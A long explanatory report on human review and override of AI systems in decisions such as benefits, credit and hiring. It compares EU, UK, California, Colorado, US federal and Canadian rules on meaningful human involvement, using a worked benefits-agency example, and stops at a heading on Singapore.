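# Human review and override authority when AI systems reduce human oversight

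## How decisions pass from people to AI systems

Human oversight of an AI system covers all the ways people watch, check, correct or stop the system while it is in use. Human review is the part of oversight in which a person examines a particular output or decision, before or after it takes effect. Both matter most where a decision can change somebody's life. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the examples of eligibility for social benefits, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Some systems in these fields learn from data, and others follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote. Either kind can be wrong, so somebody has to decide who checks the results.

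An organisation can hand over a decision to an AI system gradually, and it tends to hand over more when the results are good. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), calls this the central paradox of human oversight, because people's corrections help the system improve, and its improvement increases the pressure to reduce their role. Yet a system that is right 99% of the time may still make many wrong decisions, or a few with serious consequences.

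### The steps

Seven steps lead from a decision that a person makes alone to one in which no person takes part. The table shows each step for a benefits claim.

| Step | What a person does | What happens if that person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | Reads the file and decides | No decision |
| Decides with AI advice | Reads the file and the AI's score or draft, then decides | No decision |
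| Approves each AI decision | Signs or rejects what the AI decided | No decision |
| Supervises and can intervene | Watches the AI's decisions and stops a doubtful one | The AI's decision takes effect |
| Checks a sample | Reads a fraction of the cases | The AI's decision takes effect |
| Hears appeals only | Reopens a case when the claimant complains | The AI's decision stands |
| Plays no part | Nothing | The AI's decision stands |

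An organisation's procedures may give staff more control over decisions than they exercise in practice. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began to use a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers formally kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool, a pattern some researchers call "quasi-automation". The gap was wider in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. Software compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally required to review and validate the notices, but many passed them on without checking them properly because management had set targets for the number of notices and not for their accuracy.

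### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents usually describe the human role with three phrases, all of which appear in the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. datos.gob.es explains them with examples. With a human *in the loop*, the AI proposes and a person validates or corrects the proposal before anything happens. For example, the AI extracts data from a benefits application, checks it against other records and drafts a resolution, and an employee decides and signs. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person monitors the overall operation and can step in. Banks use this arrangement for fraud detection because there are too many transactions for a person to check each one. A human *in command* decides what the system is for, how much risk is acceptable and when to suspend it. A fourth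 phrase, human *out of the loop*, describes a system that runs without any intervention, such as software that adjusts a building's air conditioning.

Sources use these terms inconsistently, however. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates "in command" with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions about safety risks in a clinical trial. Under the Spanish portal's definitions, that researcher is in the loop. *Human oversight*, datacraft's practical guide for people who build AI, includes intervention during the system's design in "on the loop". A policy that promises a human in the loop is therefore unclear unless it also states what the human does and when.

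### Needed for the decision, or able to correct it

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose replacing the picture of a loop with a causal test of whether there would be a decision without a given person. They define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person could still prevent, change or override one. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

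The difference between approving and vetoing a decision is easy to miss because the two roles can look alike from the outside. At level 5 of the well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between these levels, although the scale presents the change as one more increment of machine authority. For example, suppose the caseworker who checks benefit decisions is ill for a day and nobody steps in. If the agency requires approval, no letters go out and a backlog builds up. If it allows a veto until five o'clock, every letter goes out at five, including the wrong ones.

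In the table above, the line between approving each decision and supervising separates people whose involvement is required from people who can at most make corrections. How much they can correct depends on timing. Someone who can step in before a decision takes effect can protect the claimant concerned, even if they check decisions in a batch hours after the system makes them. Someone who reads last week's log can only change how the system treats later claimants, by adjusting its settings or having it retrained. Baum and Laux add a third possibility, in which people set limits in advance on what the system may decide and revise them with experience. This comes close to what others call being in command. Appeals fit their scheme less well, because an appeal comes after the decision has taken effect but can still reverse it.

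One system may also give the same person different roles for different decisions. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car waits for the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A benefits agency could likewise let the AI grant claims by itself but require a person's signature on every refusal. Oversight is better described by type of decision, because one label for a whole system will usually be wrong for some of its decisions.

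None of this measures how well a person checks. A caseworker who clicks "approve" on every claim without judging it provides no oversight, even if no claim can go through without that click.

### A running example

A hypothetical benefits agency makes 1,000 decisions a day. Its twenty caseworkers each read 50 cases at nine minutes a case, a full working day of seven and a half hours. The agency then adopts an AI system that decides claims and gets 4% of them wrong, or about 40 a day. It keeps two caseworkers to review the system's decisions. Together they have 900 minutes a day, down from 9,000.

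Under plan A, the two caseworkers read 100 cases drawn at random, still at nine minutes each, and correct any mistakes they find before the letters go out. The AI decides the other 900 cases. Under plan B, the same two caseworkers must sign off on all 1,000 decisions before the letters go out, which leaves them 54 seconds a case.

Both plans use the same amount of human attention, but plan B gives a tenth as much to each case it reviews. The usual labels would still make plan B the more cautious arrangement, because it keeps a human in the loop for every claimant, while plan A leaves 900 claimants a day with nobody who must agree to the decision or is in a position to stop it.

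Because plan A reviews a random tenth of the cases, on average about 4 of the day's 40 wrong decisions reach a caseworker who has time to study them, and about 36 take effect unread. Under plan B all 40 reach a caseworker, for less than a minute each. If nine minutes is long enough to find every error, plan B corrects more of them only when the 54-second check finds more than one in ten. A quick check might well find that many, but it may not if the errors show only when somebody reads the whole file. Plan A also lets the agency use the share of errors in its random sample to estimate the share among the 900 cases nobody read, and so decide whether the system needs repair. The rejections under plan B give a comparable figure only if the caseworkers notice most of the errors.

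### From the French law of 1978 to the AI Act

France limited automated decisions by law well before modern AI. The French Senate adopted the final text of a data protection bill, the *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), on 21 December 1977, and it became law the following month. Under Article 2, a court decision that involves an assessment of human conduct may not rest on an automated profile of the person, while an administrative or private decision of the same kind may draw on such a profile, but not as its only basis. Article 3 gives people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results held against them.

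Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a qualified right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right applied only if the decision had legal or other significant effects and the processing evaluated something personal, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Very few countries, Portugal and Spain among them, had similar rules when the EU adopted the directive, according to *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000).

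Two ideas in the drafting history that Bygrave quotes still shape the subject. In 1992 the European Commission feared that a computer's output would look so objective that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it. This is an early description of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Commission also accepted less human involvement in favorable decisions than in unfavorable ones. It was willing to let a lender grant loans on an automatic score alone, so long as people with a poor score had some safeguard, such as a "flesh and blood" study of their case before the final answer.

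The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. It kept the right as Article 22, where the word "solely" still leaves unclear how much a person must contribute to a decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom replaced its version of the rule in February 2026. The UK now permits significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they involve specially protected data such as health records.

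The EU AI Act of 2024 distinguishes the provider, which builds or supplies an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it (here, the benefits agency). The European Commission's *Article 14* summarises the central duty as designing high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in operation, in proportion to their risks, autonomy and context of use. The abilities listed in *Article 14 human oversight* include disregarding, overriding or reversing an output and safely halting the system. These powers let people correct the system, whereas the older rule's wording calls for a human contribution to the decision itself. Baum and Laux conclude that a corrective arrangement under the AI Act, if well run, may protect people better than a human in the decision chain who merely approves outputs. Article 14 can require the arrangement to be well run, but giving someone an oversight title does not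 ensure that it is.

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Duties for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and credit assessment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

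The Act lists decisions on eligibility for essential public benefits among its stand-alone high-risk uses, so a new system at the agency would have to comply from December 2027. A system already in service by then could have longer, because the transitional rule in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* requires high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly.

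Whichever date applies, the agency has four questions to answer before it chooses between its plans:

- What counts as human review? A caseworker who signs after 54 seconds has approved the claim, but may not have examined it.
- When does a cut in review matter? Both plans remove nine-tenths of the time that people used to spend on claims, and the agency has to decide whether a cut of that size changes the risk to claimants.
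- How does a doubtful case reach a person? Under plan A a claimant with unusual circumstances has one chance in ten of a human reader, the same as everybody else.
- Who can overrule the system? Reversing one refusal and switching off the AI for all 1,000 claimants are different powers, and the two caseworkers may hold only the first.

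## What counts as a real human review

Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. Under plan B, the benefits agency's caseworkers have the authority but may well lack the time.

Legislators and regulators have defined real human review in several ways, and they use the definition for two purposes. The first is to determine whether a decision counts as automated. If a person took a real part in the decision, the organisation falls outside the rule on automated decisions or has fewer duties under it. The second is to provide a remedy by letting people who receive an unfavourable decision have a person reconsider it. An organisation has to know which purpose a rule serves before it can tell whether its reviewers are good enough.

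### What "solely" means in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR lets an organisation make a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, a law authorises it, or they have explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

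Human oversight has to be more than a "token gesture", according to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in February 2018. An organisation can't avoid these rules by having an employee press a button, even though the word "solely", read literally, would allow it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatic profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. So the 900 decisions a day that nobody reads under plan A are solely automated. If a court regarded plan B's 54-second check as a token gesture, all 1,000 decisions under that plan would be too.

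The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a consumer a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the consumer asked how the agency had calculated the score, it described its method only in general terms and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

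The judges wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the consumer would have to ask the lender to explain a score it did not calculate, while the agency that calculated the score would not have to explain it. Under the ruling, a loan officer's signature does not settle whether the decision was automated, because that depends on how the lender uses the score in practice. By the same reasoning, if the benefits agency bought risk scores from a supplier and its caseworkers refused nearly every claimant with a bad one, the supplier's score could be the automated decision, whoever signed the letter. The judgment sets no threshold for how often a lender must follow the score. A lender that follows it in almost every case draws strongly on it, but it is unclear whether one that follows it in seven cases out of ten does.

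### Dutch guidance and the Uber fine

In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority put its guidance on meaningful human intervention out for consultation. The guidance covers the working conditions that make a review real: the reviewers, the technology and its design, the work process, and governance. Time pressure or a confusing screen can change the outcome of a decision even when the reviewer is competent and has full authority. An organisation that checks only its reviewers' job descriptions would miss both problems.

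Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal on suspicion of fraud, and argued that specialist staff had investigated first. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was more than symbolic. The drivers could not see what happened inside Uber's risk team, so the outcome depended on what the company could prove.

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated decision-making, almost three times the €290 million it fined the company in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States. Uber disputes the findings and is appealing, so both the findings and the amount could change.

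### The UK's version

The UK wrote the idea of meaningful involvement into the statute itself. Under Articles 22A to 22D of its version of the GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the organisation reached the decision by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

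Article 22B contains the restriction on specially protected data. For other significant decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Article 22D allows a government minister to specify by regulation that a particular arrangement does or does not involve a person meaningfully.

Because the UK now permits most solely automated decisions, a sham review has less serious consequences for a British organisation than for an EU one. An EU organisation whose human reviews are found to be a sham may have had no legal basis for its decisions, whereas a British one will more often have failed to provide the required safeguards, which it can add without changing how it decides.

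### California's three-part test

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027. In *A view from DC* (2026), Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that they cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement has three parts, and the reviewer must satisfy all of them:

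- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

These rules don't apply to a business that meets the test. Other businesses must generally offer people either an opt-out from the automated process or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. There are exceptions, such as for some tools that only assess an applicant's ability to do a job. The regulations also require businesses to keep their risk assessments up to date. They apply only to companies above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

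The second part of the test is the harder part for a busy office to meet. Plan B's caseworkers know what the AI's output means, and they can refuse to sign. But it is doubtful that a person can "analyse" a benefits file in 54 seconds, and if they cannot, the business has automated the decision even though it employs caseworkers.

From July 2027, California's SB 947 requires a person to corroborate certain decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Corroborating something ordinarily means finding support for it in a separate source. In that sense, a manager who only rereads a worker's low productivity score has not corroborated it. Comparing the score with the shift records and finding that they agree would provide at least some independent support.

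### Colorado presumes that the output mattered

In Colorado, review by a real human does not necessarily exempt a decision from the state's AI law. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, applies from 1 January 2027 and covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, including public benefits. It replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists mandatory impact assessments among the duties the legislature dropped.

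The act covers a system whose output "materially influences" one of these decisions. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The act can therefore cover a system even when a person studies the whole file and makes the final choice. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the verbs in the definition include tools that only guide or assist a decision.

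An outsider can rarely tell whether a score affected a decision, and even the person who decided may not know. The state attorney general's rules therefore put the burden of proof on the organisation. In *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), Staney, who writes about recruitment, quotes the text that the attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026. The rules presume that a system's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the organisation reviewed it before or during that decision.

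The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Such evidence includes the following:

- They independently analysed substantial information other than the output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review.
- They had expertise in the subject.
- The organisation reached a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

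In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the manager can probably rebut it by producing evidence of the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list has no such evidence.

An employer that succeeds has shown that the act does not cover its use of the tool in that decision, so the act's notices and rights do not apply. Staney doubts that many recruitment teams could do this today, because they have tracked how fast recruiters work, not how they decide. Employers bought these tools to help recruiters get through candidates faster, which reduces the time that the rules treat as evidence of real review.

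### Colorado's review on request

The act separately defines "meaningful human review", which people can request after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or materially worse terms. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision and the training to conduct the review. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it.

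Much of that information comes from the company that built the system. The act requires developers to give the organisations that use their systems a statement of known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for human review. Developers do not have to disclose source code or other trade secrets. A reviewer may therefore learn that income history was a principal factor in a refusal, but not how heavily the model weighted it.

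The act sets the 30-day deadline below, and Staney reports the others from the adopted rules:

- Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation explains the decision, the system's role in it and the person's rights.
- Within 15 days of a request for more information, it answers.
- Within 10 days of a request for human review, it confirms the request.
- Within 45 days, it completes the review, in which AI "may not assist".

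The organisation must provide a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The adopted rules specify when a company may decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The act lets people correct inaccurate personal data but not predictions or scores, so someone whose data are accurate but whose score is wrong may have little recourse if the company refuses a review.

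### Objections to the Colorado rules

Business groups objected to the presumption while the rules were still in draft. The 6 October version presumed that the output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion would trigger the presumption. Companies would also have less reason to pay for human review if it did not take them outside the act.

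In the adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, the presumption depends on whether the organisation reviewed the output, and disagreement with the output is now listed as evidence for a rebuttal. This fixes the odd result that agreeing with the output triggered the presumption, but a reviewer who agrees must still be able to show independent work.

Crenshaw also called the draft's requirements for the review itself too prescriptive, arguing that the act requires only a trained person with authority to override. But the act's definition also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, understand the output and not default to it.

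The other complaint was about timing. AFSA (2026), an association of lenders, warned in September that companies might have two months or less between the final rules and the start date to find qualified reviewers, train them, give them access to primary evidence and set up record-keeping. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months. Other business groups raised the same problem at a public hearing on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

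By contrast, EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed two days before the hearing, Kerry Thornhill called for reasons specific to each decision and records of what human reviewers considered. People need those reasons to know what to challenge, and anyone checking afterwards needs the records to tell whether the reviewer opened the file.

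### Where enforcement stands

As of early December 2026, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, according to Staney. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and individuals cannot sue under it. The law firm Proskauer says the attorney general must first give an organisation notice and 60 days to fix a violation, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, although that statement does not bind the office.

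A court case may delay enforcement further. Staney reports that a court order has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. However, the order that *Inside Colorado’s Senate Bill 26-189* describes dates from 27 April 2026 and concerned the 2024 law, which the governor had not yet replaced. If the hold rests on that order alone, it may not cover the new act. The duties still start on 1 January 2027, and a company that waits for the ruling will have no records of the reviews it carried out in the meantime.

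### The tests compared

The table compares the tests that specify what a reviewer must have or do. It leaves out the UK's statute because that statute leaves "meaningful" largely undefined.

| Element | EU guidelines on Article 22 | California's human involvement | Colorado, review on request | Colorado, evidence against the presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change the decision | Can make or change the decision | Can approve, modify or override the decision | Could conduct their own review |
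| Competence | Competent to change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Has training in the review | Has expertise in the subject |
| Information | Considers all relevant data | Analyses the output and other relevant information | Considers available primary evidence and understands the output | Analyses substantial information besides the output |
| Time | No separate requirement | No separate requirement | A deadline, but no minimum | Had the time reasonably necessary |
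| Independence | Has actual influence on the result | Bases the decision on their own analysis | Does not default to the output and has no help from AI | Reviews independently; disagreement counts as evidence |

All four tests include authority, which is the easiest element for an organisation to supply because a job description can grant it. This authority covers one decision at a time, so it is narrower than the power to halt a whole system, which the EU AI Act requires. An organisation that reduces human review cuts the time reviewers have, yet only Colorado's rebuttal evidence mentions time directly. Time matters indirectly in the other tests, because reviewers need enough of it to consider all the relevant data. An organisation that measured only its reviewers' authority and training would not detect the difference between nine minutes a case and 54 seconds.

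### Approval in about a second

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that company doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, signed claim denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A Cigna system first flagged claims for tests and procedures that the insurer did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 of these claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the system was simple sorting technology that did not use AI, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care.

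Whether the software was AI makes little difference to the tests, since fixed rules can automate a decision too. The doctors had the authority to approve a claim and the training to judge it, but they reportedly had neither the evidence in front of them nor the time to read it. Their review fails every column of the table. Even the average review time overstates the attention each patient received, because a doctor who signs 50 denials with one click has spent a minute on the whole list without considering any patient individually.

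An insurer could reply that a fixed rule needs no second look because, if the policy does not cover a test for a given diagnosis, a doctor who reads the whole file will reach the same answer. Crenshaw makes a similar argument about Colorado, where the Chamber wanted the rules to exclude tools that only apply thresholds people set in advance. This argument may be a reason to openly remove the doctor from the process, but it does not make the click a review. It also works only if the codes on the claim are correct and the policy has no exceptions.

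The 54 seconds under plan B are 45 times as long as Cigna's average, and none of these laws sets a minimum review time. How long a review needs to take depends on the question. Less than a minute may be plenty to confirm that a claimant is over 67, but it is hard to defend for a claim that depends on medical letters and irregular income, given that the agency's own staff used to spend nine minutes on a file.

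### A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary

Suppose the AI refuses a claim because it missed a letter showing that the claimant lost a job in March. It then writes a summary for the caseworker that puts the claimant's income above the limit. The caseworker has plenty of time and full authority to overturn the refusal, reads the summary carefully, and agrees with the AI. The review fails because the caseworker saw only the summary, which was based on the same error as the refusal.

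Colorado's act does not count a tool as automated decision-making technology if a person uses it solely to summarise or organise information for human review. An employer can therefore have software condense a long application before a manager decides, as long as the software does not also score or recommend. But once the applicant asks for a review, the reviewer must examine the primary evidence and may not use AI to help. California's test does not ban AI help, but it requires the reviewer to analyse other relevant information as well as the tool's output.

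Reviewers should be allowed to use summaries at some stages, as long as they can open the underlying documents and do so for the facts that determine the decision. Nobody reads every page of a 400-page medical file with equal attention, and a summary that links each statement to its source can help a reviewer find the right page. It also helps if different systems write the summary and make the decision, because they are less likely to miss the same document.

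### A reviewer who always agrees because the AI is right

The definition of meaningful review does not exclude Crenshaw's trained reviewer. It requires the ability to reach a different result, which a reviewer can have without ever using it. But that ability is hard to prove, because a careful reviewer of a perfect system leaves the same record of approvals as a careless reviewer of any system.

The record is more informative if the organisation knows how often the system is wrong. At the benefits agency's error rate of 4%, a caseworker who catches every error would have only about a 1.7% chance (0.96^100) of agreeing with the AI 100 times in a row. 100 approvals in a row would therefore be strong evidence that the caseworker is missing errors. If the AI were wrong in only 1 in 1,000 cases, the same caseworker would have about a 90% chance of agreeing 100 times in a row, so the run would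 be almost no evidence of missed errors.

Agreement is therefore a reason to look at how the reviewer works. The evidence that Colorado accepts shows this reasonably well, as the hiring manager in its example can agree with every score and still point to interviews and work samples. But one item on the list needs care, because if disagreement counts in an employer's favour, a manager has a reason to reject a sound recommendation now and then just to have a disagreement on record. That would be a false override, a human correction that replaces a right output with a wrong one, and it would harm a candidate.

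In SCHUFA, by contrast, a lender's near-total agreement with the score helped show that the score was the real decision. The two can be reconciled. Near-total agreement makes it likely that people are following the system, so an organisation that claims otherwise should be able to show what else its staff looked at.

### Review available only on appeal

If an AI decides every claim and a person looks only at appeals, the original decisions are solely automated under EU law, no matter how good the appeal process is. The appeal can still be a meaningful review for the claimant who brings it. Article 22 of the GDPR requires human intervention as a safeguard in many such cases, California accepts a human appeal as an alternative to an opt-out, and Colorado grants a right to review only after an adverse outcome.

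An appeal process doesn't help people who don't appeal. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal its batch denials. Suppose half of the benefits agency's 40 wrong decisions a day are wrongful refusals, and 5% of those claimants appeal. A person then reviews one wrongful refusal a day, and the other 19 stand. The remaining 20 errors favour the claimants, who have little reason to complain, although they may have to repay the money if the agency later discovers the mistake.

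Delay can also make an appeal worthless. If an employer in Colorado rejects a job applicant on 1 February 2027, it may wait until 3 March to send its explanation. If the applicant then asks for a review on 10 March, and the deadline runs from the request, the employer has until 24 April to finish. That is 82 days after the rejection, and somebody else may already be doing the job.

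## When a reduction in human oversight is material

A reduction in human oversight is material if it is large enough to change the risk that an organisation accepted when it approved the AI system. Accountants similarly call an error in a company's accounts material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on those accounts. For an AI system, the relevant decision is the approval, so a reduction is material if the managers who approved the system would have refused it or asked for more safeguards had they known how little review would remain.

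Many changes do not meet this test. The benefits agency could move its caseworkers to another office or redesign their screens without affecting any claimant. Even a large cut in review may not be material. If the agency stops asking a second person to check claimants' ages against a reliable population register, it removes thousands of checks a month but adds very little risk. A small cut can matter much more. If the only caseworker who understands self-employed claimants' accounts retires, there may be nobody left who can spot when one of those claimants is wrongly refused.

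The baseline for comparison should be the level of review at the time of approval. An organisation that compares each year only with the year before can miss a large cut made in small steps. For example, ten 10% cuts in a row would reduce the review time per case from nine minutes to about three.

### Five parts of oversight

To say how far oversight has fallen, an organisation needs to measure it. The five parts in the table are a working list that no law or standard uses in exactly this form. The last three come from the legal tests of a meaningful review. Those tests apply to one review at a time, so the first two parts cover the share of cases that a person reviews and the timing of the review.

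| Part | Before the AI | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases reviewed | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Timing | Before the decision takes effect | Before it takes effect for the sample, never for the rest | Before the decision takes effect |
| Time and information per case | Nine minutes with the full file | Nine minutes with the full file | 54 seconds, with a file there is little time to read |
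| Competence and independence | A trained caseworker forms a view from the file | The same caseworker checks the AI's decision against the file | The same caseworker has little besides the AI's decision to go on |
| Power to change the result | Makes the decision | Can correct any decision in the sample | Can refuse to sign any decision |

Both plans cut total review time by 90%, plan A by reviewing a smaller share of cases and plan B by spending less time on each. A manager who looked only at the first row would miss plan B's reduction.

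The same amount of human attention can give different levels of protection, because some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose that 10 of the AI's 40 daily errors are obvious at a glance, such as a wrong date of birth, and that the other 30 show only when somebody reads the whole file. Plan B catches the 10 obvious errors, while plan A's random sample catches on average one obvious error and three hidden ones. Plan B corrects more errors in total, but it misses all the hidden ones, which probably fall mostly on claimants with complicated lives. If only two of the 40 errors were obvious, plan B would catch half as many as plan A. In either case, the reduction in oversight could be material even though a person still looks at every decision.

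More of one part can't always make up for less of another. However much time reviewers have for each case, they can't protect anyone unless they can both see the file and change the result. An organisation should therefore record all five parts separately for each type of decision.

### Laws that ask how much the AI's output matters

Several governments use the degree of reliance on an AI system to decide which rules apply to it. Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* lists the four conditions, of which a system must meet at least one. The provider must intend it to:

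- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment "without proper human review";
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The Act's preamble illustrates the third condition with software that flags grades inconsistent with a teacher's earlier grading pattern. The software replaces the teacher's assessment if the school changes flagged grades automatically, but not if the school reviews them first.

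A provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", according to draft European Commission guidelines quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The law firm Freshfields explains that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a human overseer does not alter. The kind of human involvement can still help a provider argue that the system performs only a limited or preparatory function. An AI that sorts documents before a caseworker reads them might therefore qualify for the exemption, but the system under plan B would not, because it decides the claim before the caseworker signs.

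The agency could not avoid this by buying separate tools to extract the facts, score the claimant and draft the letter. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI* reports that the draft treats systems as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The exemption is also unavailable for any listed system that profiles people, and software that evaluates a claimant's personal circumstances may well do so.

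Intended purpose is easier for a regulator to check than daily practice, but it can go out of date. A provider may have sold a tool for preparatory work to an office that now follows the tool's output in every case. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer that changes the intended purpose of such a tool so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It is less clear whether an office changes a tool's purpose when its staff stop questioning the results.

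US federal agencies apply an equivalent test under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued on 3 April 2025. An AI system is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as people's rights or safety, according to the definition quoted in the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Agencies must then follow certain practices to reduce the risk. The high-impact category merged the previous administration's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

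The word "a" allows more than one principal basis, so a refusal could rest on both an AI score and a medical report. The phrase still sets a higher threshold than Colorado's rules, which presume that an output influenced a decision if the organisation reviewed it beforehand. A cut in human review can also move a system into the high-impact category without any change to the software. A caseworker who has nine minutes may treat the AI's score as one fact among many, but one who has 54 seconds has little else on which to base the decision.

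### Canada sets the review by the impact

Canada's federal government sets the amount of human involvement in a decision according to how serious the decision is. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, which are those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by keeping a person in the process, and the directive would cover both of the benefits agency's plans.

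The department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which covers effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on the sustainability of ecosystems. Its questions include whether the system will only assist a decision-maker and whether it will replace a decision that a person would otherwise make. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the answers into a percentage score, and the score into one of four impact levels. The level also depends on how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The effects are brief and reversible at level I and permanent at level IV.

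The level determines the safeguards. Under the version of the directive in force in 2024, a system at level I or II could decide without direct human involvement, while at levels III and IV a person had to make the final decision. A test of materiality needs this link between human review and the harm that a wrong decision could do. An agency that removes the human decision-maker from a level III system has, by definition, made a material reduction in human oversight.

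The levels are less useful for smaller changes. Level II ends at a score of 50% and level III begins at 51%, so one answer on the questionnaire can determine whether a person has to make the final decision. A requirement that a person make the final decision also does not specify how long they should spend on it. Unlike plan A, plan B satisfies the wording of the requirement, because a caseworker signs every letter.

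### Reliance as one of Singapore's risk factors

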